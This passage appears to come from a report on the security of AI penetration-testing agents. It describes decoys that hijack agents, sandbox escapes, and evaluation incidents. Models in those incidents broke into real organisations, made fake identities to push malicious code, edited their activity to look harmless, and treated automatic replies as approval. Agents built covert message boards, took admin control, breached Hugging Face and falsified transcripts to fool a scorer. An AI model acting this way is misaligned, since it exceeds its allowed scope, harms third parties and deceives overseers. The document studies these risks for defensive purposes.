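The agents ran the decoy in 176 of the 180 runs (97.8%). In the other four, three with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one with GPT-5.5, the model refused to start the test. Every agent that began the test therefore ran the attacker's code, even though the agents knew from their instructions that the environment was untrusted. The refusals are little reassurance to an operator, who needs a model that will carry out authorised tests.

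The sample is smaller than 180 runs might suggest, because there were only three decoys, all from the same team, and the 10 tools shared a framework and the same six models. Each combination was run only once, so the results don't show how often a particular tool would fall for the same decoy. The decoy described in most detail was also on a basic server, where an agent would have fewer other leads to follow than on a real network. The result is so one-sided that it's hard to doubt the attack works, but the rate could differ from 97.8% with a different attacker's decoy on a real client's system.

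### From the worker to the operator's machine

Pasquini and colleagues divide the attack into five stages, the first of which is taking control of the worker. In METATRON, nebula and xalgorix, the three tools without a sandbox, the attacker needs only this stage, because the worker's commands run directly on the operator's machine.

In the second stage, the intruder moves from the worker to the orchestrator. The usual routes are a folder that both can write to and a network that both can use. In PentestGPT, for example, the worker could change a settings file that the orchestrator relied on. In AIRecon, the worker could reach an interface meant for the operator. The intruder could use this interface to send the model a message that seemed to come from the user. The model followed this message without scrutiny, as it would a real request.

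The third stage is persistence, which means keeping control after the operator resets the worker. In 10 of the 12 tools, the intruder could do this reliably by changing the tool's own code or settings. The intruder can also plant text in the agents' long-term memory, or in a "skill" (a stored set of instructions for a type of task), for the model to read during a later test, but this is less reliable because the model may ignore the text. Either way, a trap on one client's system could affect the tests of the operator's other clients.

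The fourth stage is escaping from the sandbox, which is often easy because workers get high privileges. The fifth is control of the operator's machine, where the intruder can carry on as in any other break-in. Ten of the 12 tools allowed some access to this machine. In eight of them, including the three that had no sandbox, the intruder could run any command on it. In RedAmon, the intruder reached only the machine's network. The researchers found no reliable route to the host from Artemis or Strix, though one may exist.

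An intruder who controlled only the worker could still use any of the 12 tools to attack outsiders. Seven of the tools had guardrails, such as RedAmon's list of about 150 sensitive domains, including government sites and banks, that the agent must not touch. But these guardrails checked only actions that came from the model, so an intruder who typed commands directly into the worker bypassed them completely. The operator would see nothing unusual on the tool's normal screens and would have to read the container's raw logs to discover the attack.

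Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no defence can reliably stop an agent from being fooled, so they propose an architecture that treats the worker as hostile from the start.

### How far the results reach

The evidence for the first stage comes from 180 runs on reproductions of the tools. For the later stages, the researchers found the routes to the host by examining the tools' actual code and settings. The figure of 10 out of 12 therefore depends on the tools' default settings, not on how good the reproductions were. An operator who runs a whole tool on a separate machine with nothing valuable on it has much less to lose.

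The authors all work at Cracken, a security company that sells its own AI-based testing platform, so they have a commercial interest in showing that free tools are unsafe. But they name the exact version of each tool and explain each escape, so the developers can check their claims. They have also released BlackSea, a defensive deception program based on the same techniques. Its release should make the work easier for others to repeat and for attackers to copy.

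Commercial services may isolate their agents better than these open-source tools do. The study doesn't show whether the agents of a company like AWS or Rapid7 would run these decoys, or how far an intruder would get if they did. Closed code doesn't guarantee better isolation, since the IBM testers found excessive privileges in both proprietary systems they examined.

An approval gate might have stopped some of the attacks. Pasquini and colleagues state that none of the tools has one, although their own feature list includes an optional one for RedAmon. A gate would only help if the person reviewing the requests were more suspicious than the agent. That person would be asked to approve running a small program that the agent had already inspected and judged harmless, and a tired tester with 50 such requests to read would probably say yes.

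Pasquini and colleagues accept that better models may learn to recognise the deception, but they expect the decoys to improve too, partly because attackers can use the same models to make them. The researchers had already automated the production of new decoys for their own tests.

### Fixes and replications

Pasquini and colleagues don't report whether they warned the developers before publishing. Since then, two weaknesses in PentAGI, one of the tools from which they escaped to the host, have appeared in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute dated 6 July, describes a medium-severity sandbox problem in the part of PentAGI that deals with Docker. The project had not yet accepted a proposed fix. It isn't clear that this is the flaw from the study, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026) credits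 the report to a user of the vulnerability database VulDB.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18593* (2026), dated 3 August, describes another sandbox weakness in the same versions of PentAGI. The weakness is low in severity and hard to exploit, but a working attack is public. According to the entry, the vendor had early notice and did not respond.

CAI's developers responded to the earlier attack, but filtering out planted instructions did not strengthen the sandbox. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning listed the sandbox as the first of their four defences and warned that a flaw in the container software could let an intruder out. In the 2026 audit, an intruder needed no such flaw because CAI's production container had so many rights. Pasquini and colleagues describe four separate ways out of it.

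The closest thing to an independent check is *Hacking the Hackers*, by Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) of Horizon3.ai, which also sells automated penetration testing. *Hacking the Hackers* compares 10,962 decisions by 21 models playing the attacker with those of 47 human red-teamers. It finds that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than it works on people. This supports the idea that agents will pursue a decoy, but that is only the beginning of a takeover, so the study does not replicate the 180 runs.

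### Other ways to take over an agent

Attacks on penetration-testing agents can come from sources other than the target. T Y and Nath sort the threats to these agents into six categories by where the attack enters. Someone who can interfere with the model's development can attack its pre-training, when it learns from a huge body of text, or its fine-tuning, when developers adapt it with further examples and ratings. Someone who can influence what the agent reads can attack its current input or its memory, and someone with access to the surrounding software can attack the messages between agents or the tools they use.

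T Y and Nath think the most realistic of these attackers is the one who influences what the agent reads, because the target itself is an untrusted source of information. Researchers have also concentrated on this attacker, as the table shows.

| Point of entry | What the attacker changes | Tests on penetration-testing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The text a model learns from | None in the studies above |
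| Fine-tuning | Later training examples, ratings or add-on modules | None in the studies above |
| Current input | Pages, files and replies from the target | Mantis, the attacks on CAI and the 180 runs with decoys |
| Memory and retrieval | Stored notes, skills or reference documents | The audit of 12 tools, after the intruder had taken the worker |
| Messages between agents | Plans, findings and tasks that agents exchange | None in the studies above |
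| Tools | Tool interfaces, tool descriptions, plugins and outputs | The audit, for weak interfaces but not for false tool descriptions |

Where the table has gaps, the survey relies on research into other kinds of agents. In one experiment it cites, a harmful input to one agent spread exponentially through a population of agents. Another showed that a series of tool calls can do damage even though each call looks harmless, which defeats a guardrail that checks one step at a time. Penetration-testing agents use similar memories, messages and tools, so at least some of these results probably apply to them, but nobody can yet quantify how much.

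T Y and Nath also rate the exposure of 20 systems in each category as high, medium or low. CAI, which works with many models and outside tools, is rated high in all six. They based the ratings on published descriptions without attacking the systems, and warn readers not to treat the ratings as success rates.

Such ratings can also go out of date quickly. PentestGPT gets "low" for attacks on memory and "medium" for attacks on tools, partly because the version that T Y and Nath describe has a person check its commands. The version that Pasquini and colleagues audited works without supervision, and was one of the 10 that gave an intruder access to the host.

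Many attacks belong to more than one category. The decoy file enters as input from the target, but its damage depends on the tools and the container. T Y and Nath use cases like this to argue that defending a single point is never enough. For instance, a guard on the memory won't detect a harmful series of tool calls, and a monitor on the tools won't detect a poisoned model.

A poisoned model may be the hardest of these for an operator to detect. According to research that T Y and Nath review, harmful behaviour planted in pre-training can survive all later safety training. This matters most to operators who run an open model on their own hardware, because they have to find out for themselves where the model came from and who has modified it.

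## Why do agents leave their scope when nobody attacks them?

In 2026, agents broke into strangers' systems even when nobody was trying to make them misbehave, as attackers do with decoy files and poisoned models. The best-documented cases come from cyber evaluations, in which an AI company or an outside tester measures how well a model can attack. These evaluations are usually capture-the-flag challenges. The agent gets a fictional scenario and has to find a secret piece of text, the flag, on another machine in a simulated network called a cyber range.

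These cases have four causes, and most involve more than one. Somebody left a network path open by mistake, the agent mistook a real system for part of the exercise, it used unauthorised methods to pursue its goal, or its instructions were vague or wrong.

### Network paths left open by mistake

Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude got onto the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different model and a different victim.

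All three involved test environments belonging to Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Claude therefore didn't have to break out of the test environment, and once outside it used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

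Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a postmortem published on 14 August 2026, focuses on one of the three scenarios. The model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company steal data from a database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked that nobody was using it, but missed a little-known website with the same name. The instructions also gave the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the models kept to those addresses. In a handful of runs they attacked the real site, usually after hundreds of turns.

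Other developers' models did the same. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models, also told it was offline, exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. According to Semafor, Meta's models also compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing them. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* likewise attributes the Meta case to a misconfiguration.

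Irregular argues that all these disclosures refer to the same underlying issue, not to materially separate incidents. The Record reports that the company gave no total count, and quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found "a lot of marketing spin" in the postmortem. A single mistake may well explain most of the cases, but that doesn't reduce the number of organisations the models broke into. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and now counts four cases, all in evaluations built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

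Agents can also leave their intended scope because somebody set the limits too broadly. ComplexDiscovery describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, retrieved a benchmark's answers from GitHub because the list of permitted addresses was too broad.

Even careful builders leave unintended paths open. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built its newest cyber range, Zero Energy, with a security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI ran all the tests with the internet off. But according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a mistake in the range's router let the agent forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected machines without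 first breaking into the outer ones. This harmed nobody because the network was simulated, but a similar mistake in a commercial test could open a way into systems the client had excluded.

### Real systems mistaken for part of the exercise

An open path lets an agent reach a stranger's system but doesn't explain why the agent attacks it. According to Anthropic, Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Its prompt had ruled out internet access, and designers of cyber ranges deliberately add realistic details, so a target that looked real could still have been simulated. But as the runs went on, more signs appeared that the systems were real, and the three models reacted to them differently.

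Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the unlucky name in four runs. In all four, it eventually recognised in its reasoning (the text a model writes while working out what to do) that the company was real. In two, it rationalised that a real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of the four. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

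Claude Mythos 5 found a set-up guide that told the fictional company's new developers to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the company's machines would install it. Early in the run, it noted in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dropped the objection after convincing itself that the environment was staged. It didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the date on the machines, 2026, as proof of staging.

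The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. When the scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Its use of the date as evidence that the systems were staged is especially worrying, because models are normally used after their training data ends, and almost any real system could look staged by that standard.

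The third model, an internal research version, couldn't reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 other targets online. It broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic sees a possible trend, since only the newest of the three models stopped, but warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The newest model had still scanned thousands of strangers' systems and broken into one before it stopped.

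### Unauthorised means to an authorised goal

In AISI's own incident, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and nobody had told them they were offline. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a single hacking challenge 122 times in July, with seven models and two cyber ranges. It had turned off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure the models' full capabilities.

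In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst sequence, it tried to reach its target by inserting malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

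OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one run. According to OpenAI, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to make a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. Neither action was necessary to complete the challenge.

AISI found that the agents did all this to solve the task, and that nobody had instructed them to deceive anyone. More generally, Scientific American reports that an agent with a broad goal and access to the real world can do damage without any agenda of its own, by exploiting ambiguities in the rules. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the magazine that this has roots in an older problem in machine learning. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI had tested at least sometimes tried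 to solve a cyber evaluation through an out-of-scope or prohibited action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of its tests.

A false belief that the maintainer wasn't a real person might still explain the attack, since Mythos 5 called its targets "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the summary of its work that the model relied on just before it submitted the malicious code. They added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

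With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A false belief can't be the whole explanation if the model attacks under the same conditions in which it answers correctly.

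Järviniemi and colleagues also found flaws in the model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers call this motivated reasoning because all the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to go ahead.

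Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, and the researchers think it may have behaved better partly because it suspected that its conduct was being tested. When models did attack, they mentioned possible harm in their reasoning in 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. The experiments put each model in the middle of an attack, so they don't show how often a model would start one.

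### The September simulation

AISI ran another experiment to measure how often models start such attacks unprompted. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios with a model's help and ran each five times, for up to 200 turns. In each scenario, the agent faced a hard challenge on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Most scenarios began with a summary of those attempts. A second model simulated the network, websites and people, so the agent's actions could not affect the real world. The developers' classifiers were again turned off.

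GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack on a project outside the scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. In a typical case, the agent noticed that part of the target's software shared a name with a real open-source project and, unprompted, proposed attacking that project. It studied the maintainer, wrote the malicious code, created an account and asked for the code to be merged. Some runs ended while the agent was still struggling to open an account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

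The experiment's main weakness is that Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and sometimes gave this as its reason for going ahead. Some of its suspicions were correct, but others were mistaken, as when it dismissed a 64-character file fingerprint as fake after counting only 63 characters. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that such suspicions may have driven some of the attacks. They still consider the conduct risky because Astra often attacked targets when it was unsure whether they were real, including some it had earlier described as probably real.

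OpenAI's own test, described in *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the opposite ranking. It measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its scope. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Although both tests grew out of the summer's incidents, they rank the models differently, most likely because they used different scenarios. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a model that scores well on one such test will respect the scope of a real engagement.

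### Missing and misleading instructions

The instructions in these evaluations were much looser than normal rules of engagement. In the prompt, Anthropic wrongly told Claude that it was offline and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in and out of scope.

AISI's prompt named the networks in scope and several systems outside it, but didn't explain what the agents could do on the open internet. In its technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI acknowledges that nobody told the agents to avoid social engineering or to be careful around real people. AISI hadn't thought that models with safety training would need such instructions.

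Mistakes in some of AISI's prompts also led agents, in a number of runs, to believe that they could only solve the challenge by going beyond the intended task. This must have made unauthorised routes more attractive, but some agents took them even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

Souly and colleagues tested a clearer instruction in the 10 scenarios where Astra had most often left its scope. They added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49, a reduction of about 84% in the rate. Any operator should include this sentence, but the agent still attacked a third party in about one run in 12, though these were the worst scenarios.

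Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action at least once in 82% of the runs in these 10 scenarios. The software always sent the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of the runs Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that a human probably hadn't written it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Automatic replies like this one are standard in agent evaluations because they stop a run from stalling. In a penetration test, an agent could sensibly ask about the clinics' payment provider and take the same reply as permission to attack it.

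Agents sometimes break explicit rules outside the laboratory too. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 reported incidents with AI agents, only 30 of which took place in vendors' evaluation environments. In eight of the 199, the main cause was that an agent broke an explicit rule from its user, such as a ban on changing code. The catalogue can't show how often agents break rules, because it doesn't count the times they obeyed.

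### What the rates mean for 10,000 runs

An operator could easily reach 10,000 runs, since each engagement may involve many agents and tasks. The table shows how many of them would go wrong at each published rate.

| Source | What counts as leaving the scope | Observed rate | Expected in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, review of past runs | Breaking into a real organisation | 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500 | 0.4 |
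| AISI, July test, all models | Any unsanctioned action affecting outsiders | 10 in 122, or 8.2% | 820 |
| The same test, Mythos 5 only | The same | 9 in 43, or 20.9% | 2,090 |
| The same test, GPT-5.6 Sol only | The same | 1 in 35, or 2.9% | 290 |
| Souly and colleagues, simulation, GPT-6 Astra | Delivering malicious code to an outside project | 29.2% | 2,920 |
| The same simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 6.3% | 630 |

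At Anthropic's rate, the operator would have about a 35% chance of at least one break-in, if the runs were independent. At AISI's overall rate, it would see hundreds of unsanctioned actions, the first almost certainly within a day of starting. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, but this doesn't mean AISI's agents behaved 2,000 times as badly.

Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI included failed attempts and lesser acts such as opening accounts with outside services. None of the most serious attempts in AISI's test succeeded, so its count might be zero by Anthropic's standard.

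The runs also differed. Anthropic's 141,006 runs came from many kinds of evaluation, and Anthropic doesn't say how many had internet access. AISI's 122 runs were all attempts at one hard challenge with internet access. The AISI figure is therefore closer to the chance that an agent leaves its scope when it has internet access and a strong reason to use it. Anthropic's figure also reflects how rarely both conditions were met.

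The number of runs in which agents leave their scope depends on how many runs have an open path to somebody else's system and how often agents misuse such a path. If 1% of an operator's 10,000 runs have an open path and agents misuse it 8% of the time, the operator should expect about eight bad runs. If every run has an open path, it should expect 800. Both percentages are invented for the example, though the second is close to AISI's rate. An operator can find out how many of its runs have an open path, but it can't easily measure how its agents will behave in a situation they have never met.

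Finally, the runs weren't independent. Four of Anthropic's six came from the same scenario, with the same unlucky company name. In AISI's test, some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. An operator that puts a wrong address into a template will repeat the mistake in every run that uses it, so it may have no incidents for months and then 50 in one night. Irregular puts its own rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but this is weak support for Anthropic's figure because the two partly count the same events.

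### Configuration errors or the models' own conduct?

Anthropic describes its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and environment around the model. This description is reasonable. The companies told their models to attack, told them everything they could see was simulated, switched off the usual safeguards and then accidentally connected them to the internet. A human contestant given the same instructions might also have attacked the website with the matching name. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened.

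Irregular argues that the incident with the matching name shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the site was so badly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. That argument addresses only the models' ability, and the models differed on the separate question of whether they should attack the site.

The configuration explains how the Anthropic incidents started better than it explains what followed. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a company was real. Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its package and a phone number to get the account, so it tried several ways of getting money for the number. Anthropic says that this fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed, and that a human participant would probably have realised by then that the package was real.

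The configuration explains even less of what happened at AISI. The agents had internet access by design and a list of the networks in scope, and some of them could have solved the challenge as intended. Most runs stayed within the scope, including all 44 with the other five models, but Mythos 5 left it in about a fifth of its runs. The prompts and ranges varied, so the comparison isn't clean, but it's hard to attribute the whole difference to the set-up. The results of Järviniemi and colleagues are also strong evidence against the view that the models were simply misinformed.

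Both explanations are therefore partly right, but how much each one explains varies by case. In the Irregular cases, closing the network path would have prevented all the harm, however the models reasoned. At AISI, the operator wanted the path open and relied on the models to judge how to use it.

### How far evaluations resemble commercial tests

A commercial operator would normally use a public model with its safeguards on, so its agents might behave better than those in the laboratory. How much better is uncertain, because operators have a reason to seek models with weaker safeguards, which would bring them closer to the laboratory's conditions. Irregular found in its evaluations that most classifiers also flag legitimate attacks as problematic.

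Commercial agents are also less likely to think they are in a game if the operator tells them the target is real. They can still make a similar mistake about who owns a system. The dental clinics' booking site may link to machines that carry the clinics' name but belong to a hosting firm, and an agent could attack those machines, believing they are in scope. Some models may also decide that a real client is simulated, as Mythos 5 did with the maintainer.

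A commercial test is in one respect more dangerous than most evaluations. Many penetration tests need the internet access that Irregular left open by accident, because the client's website is usually on the internet. Its suppliers and customers are online too, so agents could also reach their systems.

According to Help Net Security, the Zero Energy range had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to an attack, no real users and no cloud services. As with the benchmarks, success there doesn't show whether an agent would avoid doing damage. A real client's defenders might stop an agent that leaves its scope early on, at least while it is still on the client's network.

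AISI's experience suggests that agents are most likely to look for a way around the rules when they believe they have run out of permitted routes. A capture-the-flag challenge normally has a solution, and an agent that stops without the flag has failed. But a penetration test can end with the finding that the testers didn't get in, which is useful to the client and often good news. An operator can tell its agents this at the start and accept such a report without sending them back to try harder.

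## What changes when many agents work together?

Agents that share a task also share notes, credentials and machines, so the failure rate for single runs is a poor guide to what a group will do. Together, the agents may hold a combination of permissions that the operator would never give to one agent. They can act on each other's mistakes, all make the same mistake at once, or overload a service that could easily handle any one of them. These problems concern much of the field, since 11 of the 20 penetration-testing systems that T Y and Nath survey use several agents.

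### Permissions that are safe apart

Suppose the dental clinics' operator runs three agents and limits each sensibly. The first reads the staff portal's pages, which an intruder may have altered, but can't open the patient database or send anything outside the test. The second can query the database to confirm that a flaw exposes it, but never sees a web page. The third can post to a public support site where the maker of the portal's software answers questions, but can't see the portal or the database.

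Each agent looks safe on its own. A hostile page could hijack the reading agent, but that agent has no access to sensitive data. The database agent has that access but reads no outside content. The publishing agent can send messages to outsiders but has no sensitive data to include in them.

The operator then gives all three agents a shared notebook. An intruder adds a message to one of the portal's error pages, claiming that the software's maker needs 20 sample records to diagnose the fault. The reading agent summarises this in the notebook as an open task. The database agent treats the notebook as the other agents' work, so it fetches 20 patients' records and adds them to the entry. The publishing agent finds a support request with the records attached and posts it, making the patients' names and treatments public.

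Every agent stayed within its own permissions, so checking each action separately would have given no reason to block any of them. The summary also removed the main clue, that the request came from a page the target controls. Anyone who can edit that page can use the notebook to query the database and read the answer on the support site. The same leak could happen without an intruder if the maker really had asked its customers for samples but the clinics had never agreed to send any.

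An operator therefore has to work out what the agents can do as a group. Breaking one link is enough to stop a leak. For instance, if the database agent could write only row counts to the notebook, the publishing agent would have no records to post. Finding the links is the hard part, because any agent can pass anything to any other through a free-text notebook. With 20 agents, there are 380 such routes.

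### Shared mistakes, credentials and traffic

A false finding lasts longer and does more damage when agents share memory. Suppose the reconnaissance agent misreads the version number of the booking site's software and records that the site has a known vulnerability. Three exploitation agents then spend the night trying to use it. If the validator reads the same entry before it starts, the entry may bias it toward treating an ambiguous reply as success.

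Agreement between agents also becomes weaker evidence when they share notes. If three agents each had a 5% chance of misreading the version and worked independently, all three would get it wrong about once in 8,000 tests. If two of them copy the first agent's note, all three are wrong once in 20 tests. The client's report may show three agents agreeing in either case.

An attacker can plant a false finding. T Y and Nath point out that poisoned memory can influence an agent over many steps, and they cite research in which a few planted passages could control the output of systems that look things up in a collection of documents. In a penetration test, an attacker might protect a way in by getting the group to record that it has already tested the vulnerable page and found nothing.

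When agents pass on credentials, the limits on their use tend to get lost. In the clinics' test, a person approved one login with the discovered database password. If the exploitation agent copies that password into the notebook, another agent can log in again without asking or knowing about the limit. A plain password works for every agent that reads it, even after the agent that found it has stopped. A broker's handle avoids this problem because it works in only one session.

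Agents that run on the same model with the same instructions are also likely to make the same choice in the same situation. Suppose the portal locks an account after five failed logins, and the operator allows each agent three tries. A single agent that keeps to its limit can't lock anyone out. But if 40 agents all pick the head receptionist's account, they can make 120 attempts between them and lock her out.

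Limits on traffic can fail in the same way. Ten requests a second from one agent may be harmless, but 200 agents at that rate send 2,000 a second. If the site slows down, agents that get no reply may try again and add to the load. The limit has to apply to the whole group, so something outside the agents has to count their requests.

### How separate runs found each other

Most of these failures appeared in the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI calls the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. OpenAI describes the breach in a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt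 (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI meant to keep most of its agents apart. Each ran in its own container, often without internet access. But many could use Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted for agents to install programs from. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it couldn't reach. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but the attempt left a file in Artifactory.

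Four days later, another agent was missing a file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for an upload. The next day, other agents began finding notes like this and adding their own. The agents built this first message board using only the shared Artifactory credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a vulnerability.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the message board. On 26 June, agents in an evaluation called ExploitGym made themselves administrators of Artifactory. In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a particular software vulnerability and retrieve a flag. On 4 July, the agents' traffic took Artifactory down. Some staff had already seen parts of this activity, but the people who dealt with the outage didn't understand what the message board meant.

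OpenAI replaced Artifactory with a fresh copy, which erased the board, and stopped giving new runs the shared credentials. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. The next day, one of them concluded that its task was impossible because the vulnerability it had to use could never reveal the flag. It noticed that other agents were using the same store and that it could create folders there, so it created one whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

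OpenAI had removed the agents' shared credentials but left the service in place. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could post to the new board with only the permissions it needed to install packages. Other agents had set up a smaller board by a different method about five hours earlier, so the idea did not depend on one unusually inventive agent.

### From the message board to Hugging Face

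The agents got onto the internet and into other organisations' systems by exploiting flaws in the software they could reach and using credentials they found. On 10 July, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to get private files from Hugging Face's servers. After another agent repeated the method and posted it, hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own code on one of the servers.

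By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face workers, the server environments that process the site's datasets. They had also gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one worker to having administrator rights across several clusters of machines. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack.

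About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, posting over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

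Other agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. The same day, agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to gain administrator control again. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

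The credential therefore remained after the agents that stole it were gone, and it passed to a model that had played no part in the theft. Something similar happened at Hugging Face. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Another agent never connected to the compromised servers but read data from them on a public page, where other agents had uploaded it. These are real versions of the dental example, in which one agent obtained the data and another made it public.

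### A search for a check that did not exist

The agents could have passed their tasks without attacking anyone. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full study, reports that within four hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task.

The agents didn't rely on a flag they had obtained in the wrong way because they thought the scorer, the program that grades the answers, would read their transcripts and reject it. They got this idea from the published paper on ExploitGym, and their instructions also said that they would fail if they used any approach other than the intended one. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made this check, but about 700 agents joined an attack that was largely an attempt to learn how to get past it.

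The clearest example in the breach of a false finding spreading through shared memory began when the agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer and told it that the scorer was strict. The newcomer had the same task and a much larger budget, and it became the group's main organiser. During its active periods it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and other agents passed its work on. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that began with this newcomer.

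The organiser divided the work into three projects. Some agents tried to replace their target with an easier version, some looked for ways to interfere with the scorer, and others tried to alter their own transcripts. The last project partly worked, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, show false results for commands, though every case the researchers found was a small test. The agents wanted to deceive the scorer and rarely mentioned deceiving people, but a human investigator would have read the same transcripts.

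Some of this work required a group. An agent stops when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer grades it. Agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the board once grading began. An agent that left a program gained nothing and risked failing its own task, so "recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. In one experiment, the program sent the board the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

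### Where the cooperation broke down

The group also made many mistakes. Agents' containers occasionally crashed and returned to an earlier state, and the agents tried to predict when this would happen. One agent saw two waves of resets, assumed the interval would repeat and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the next wave came much later. Other agents corrected some predictions like this, so a shared record can remove errors as well as spread them.

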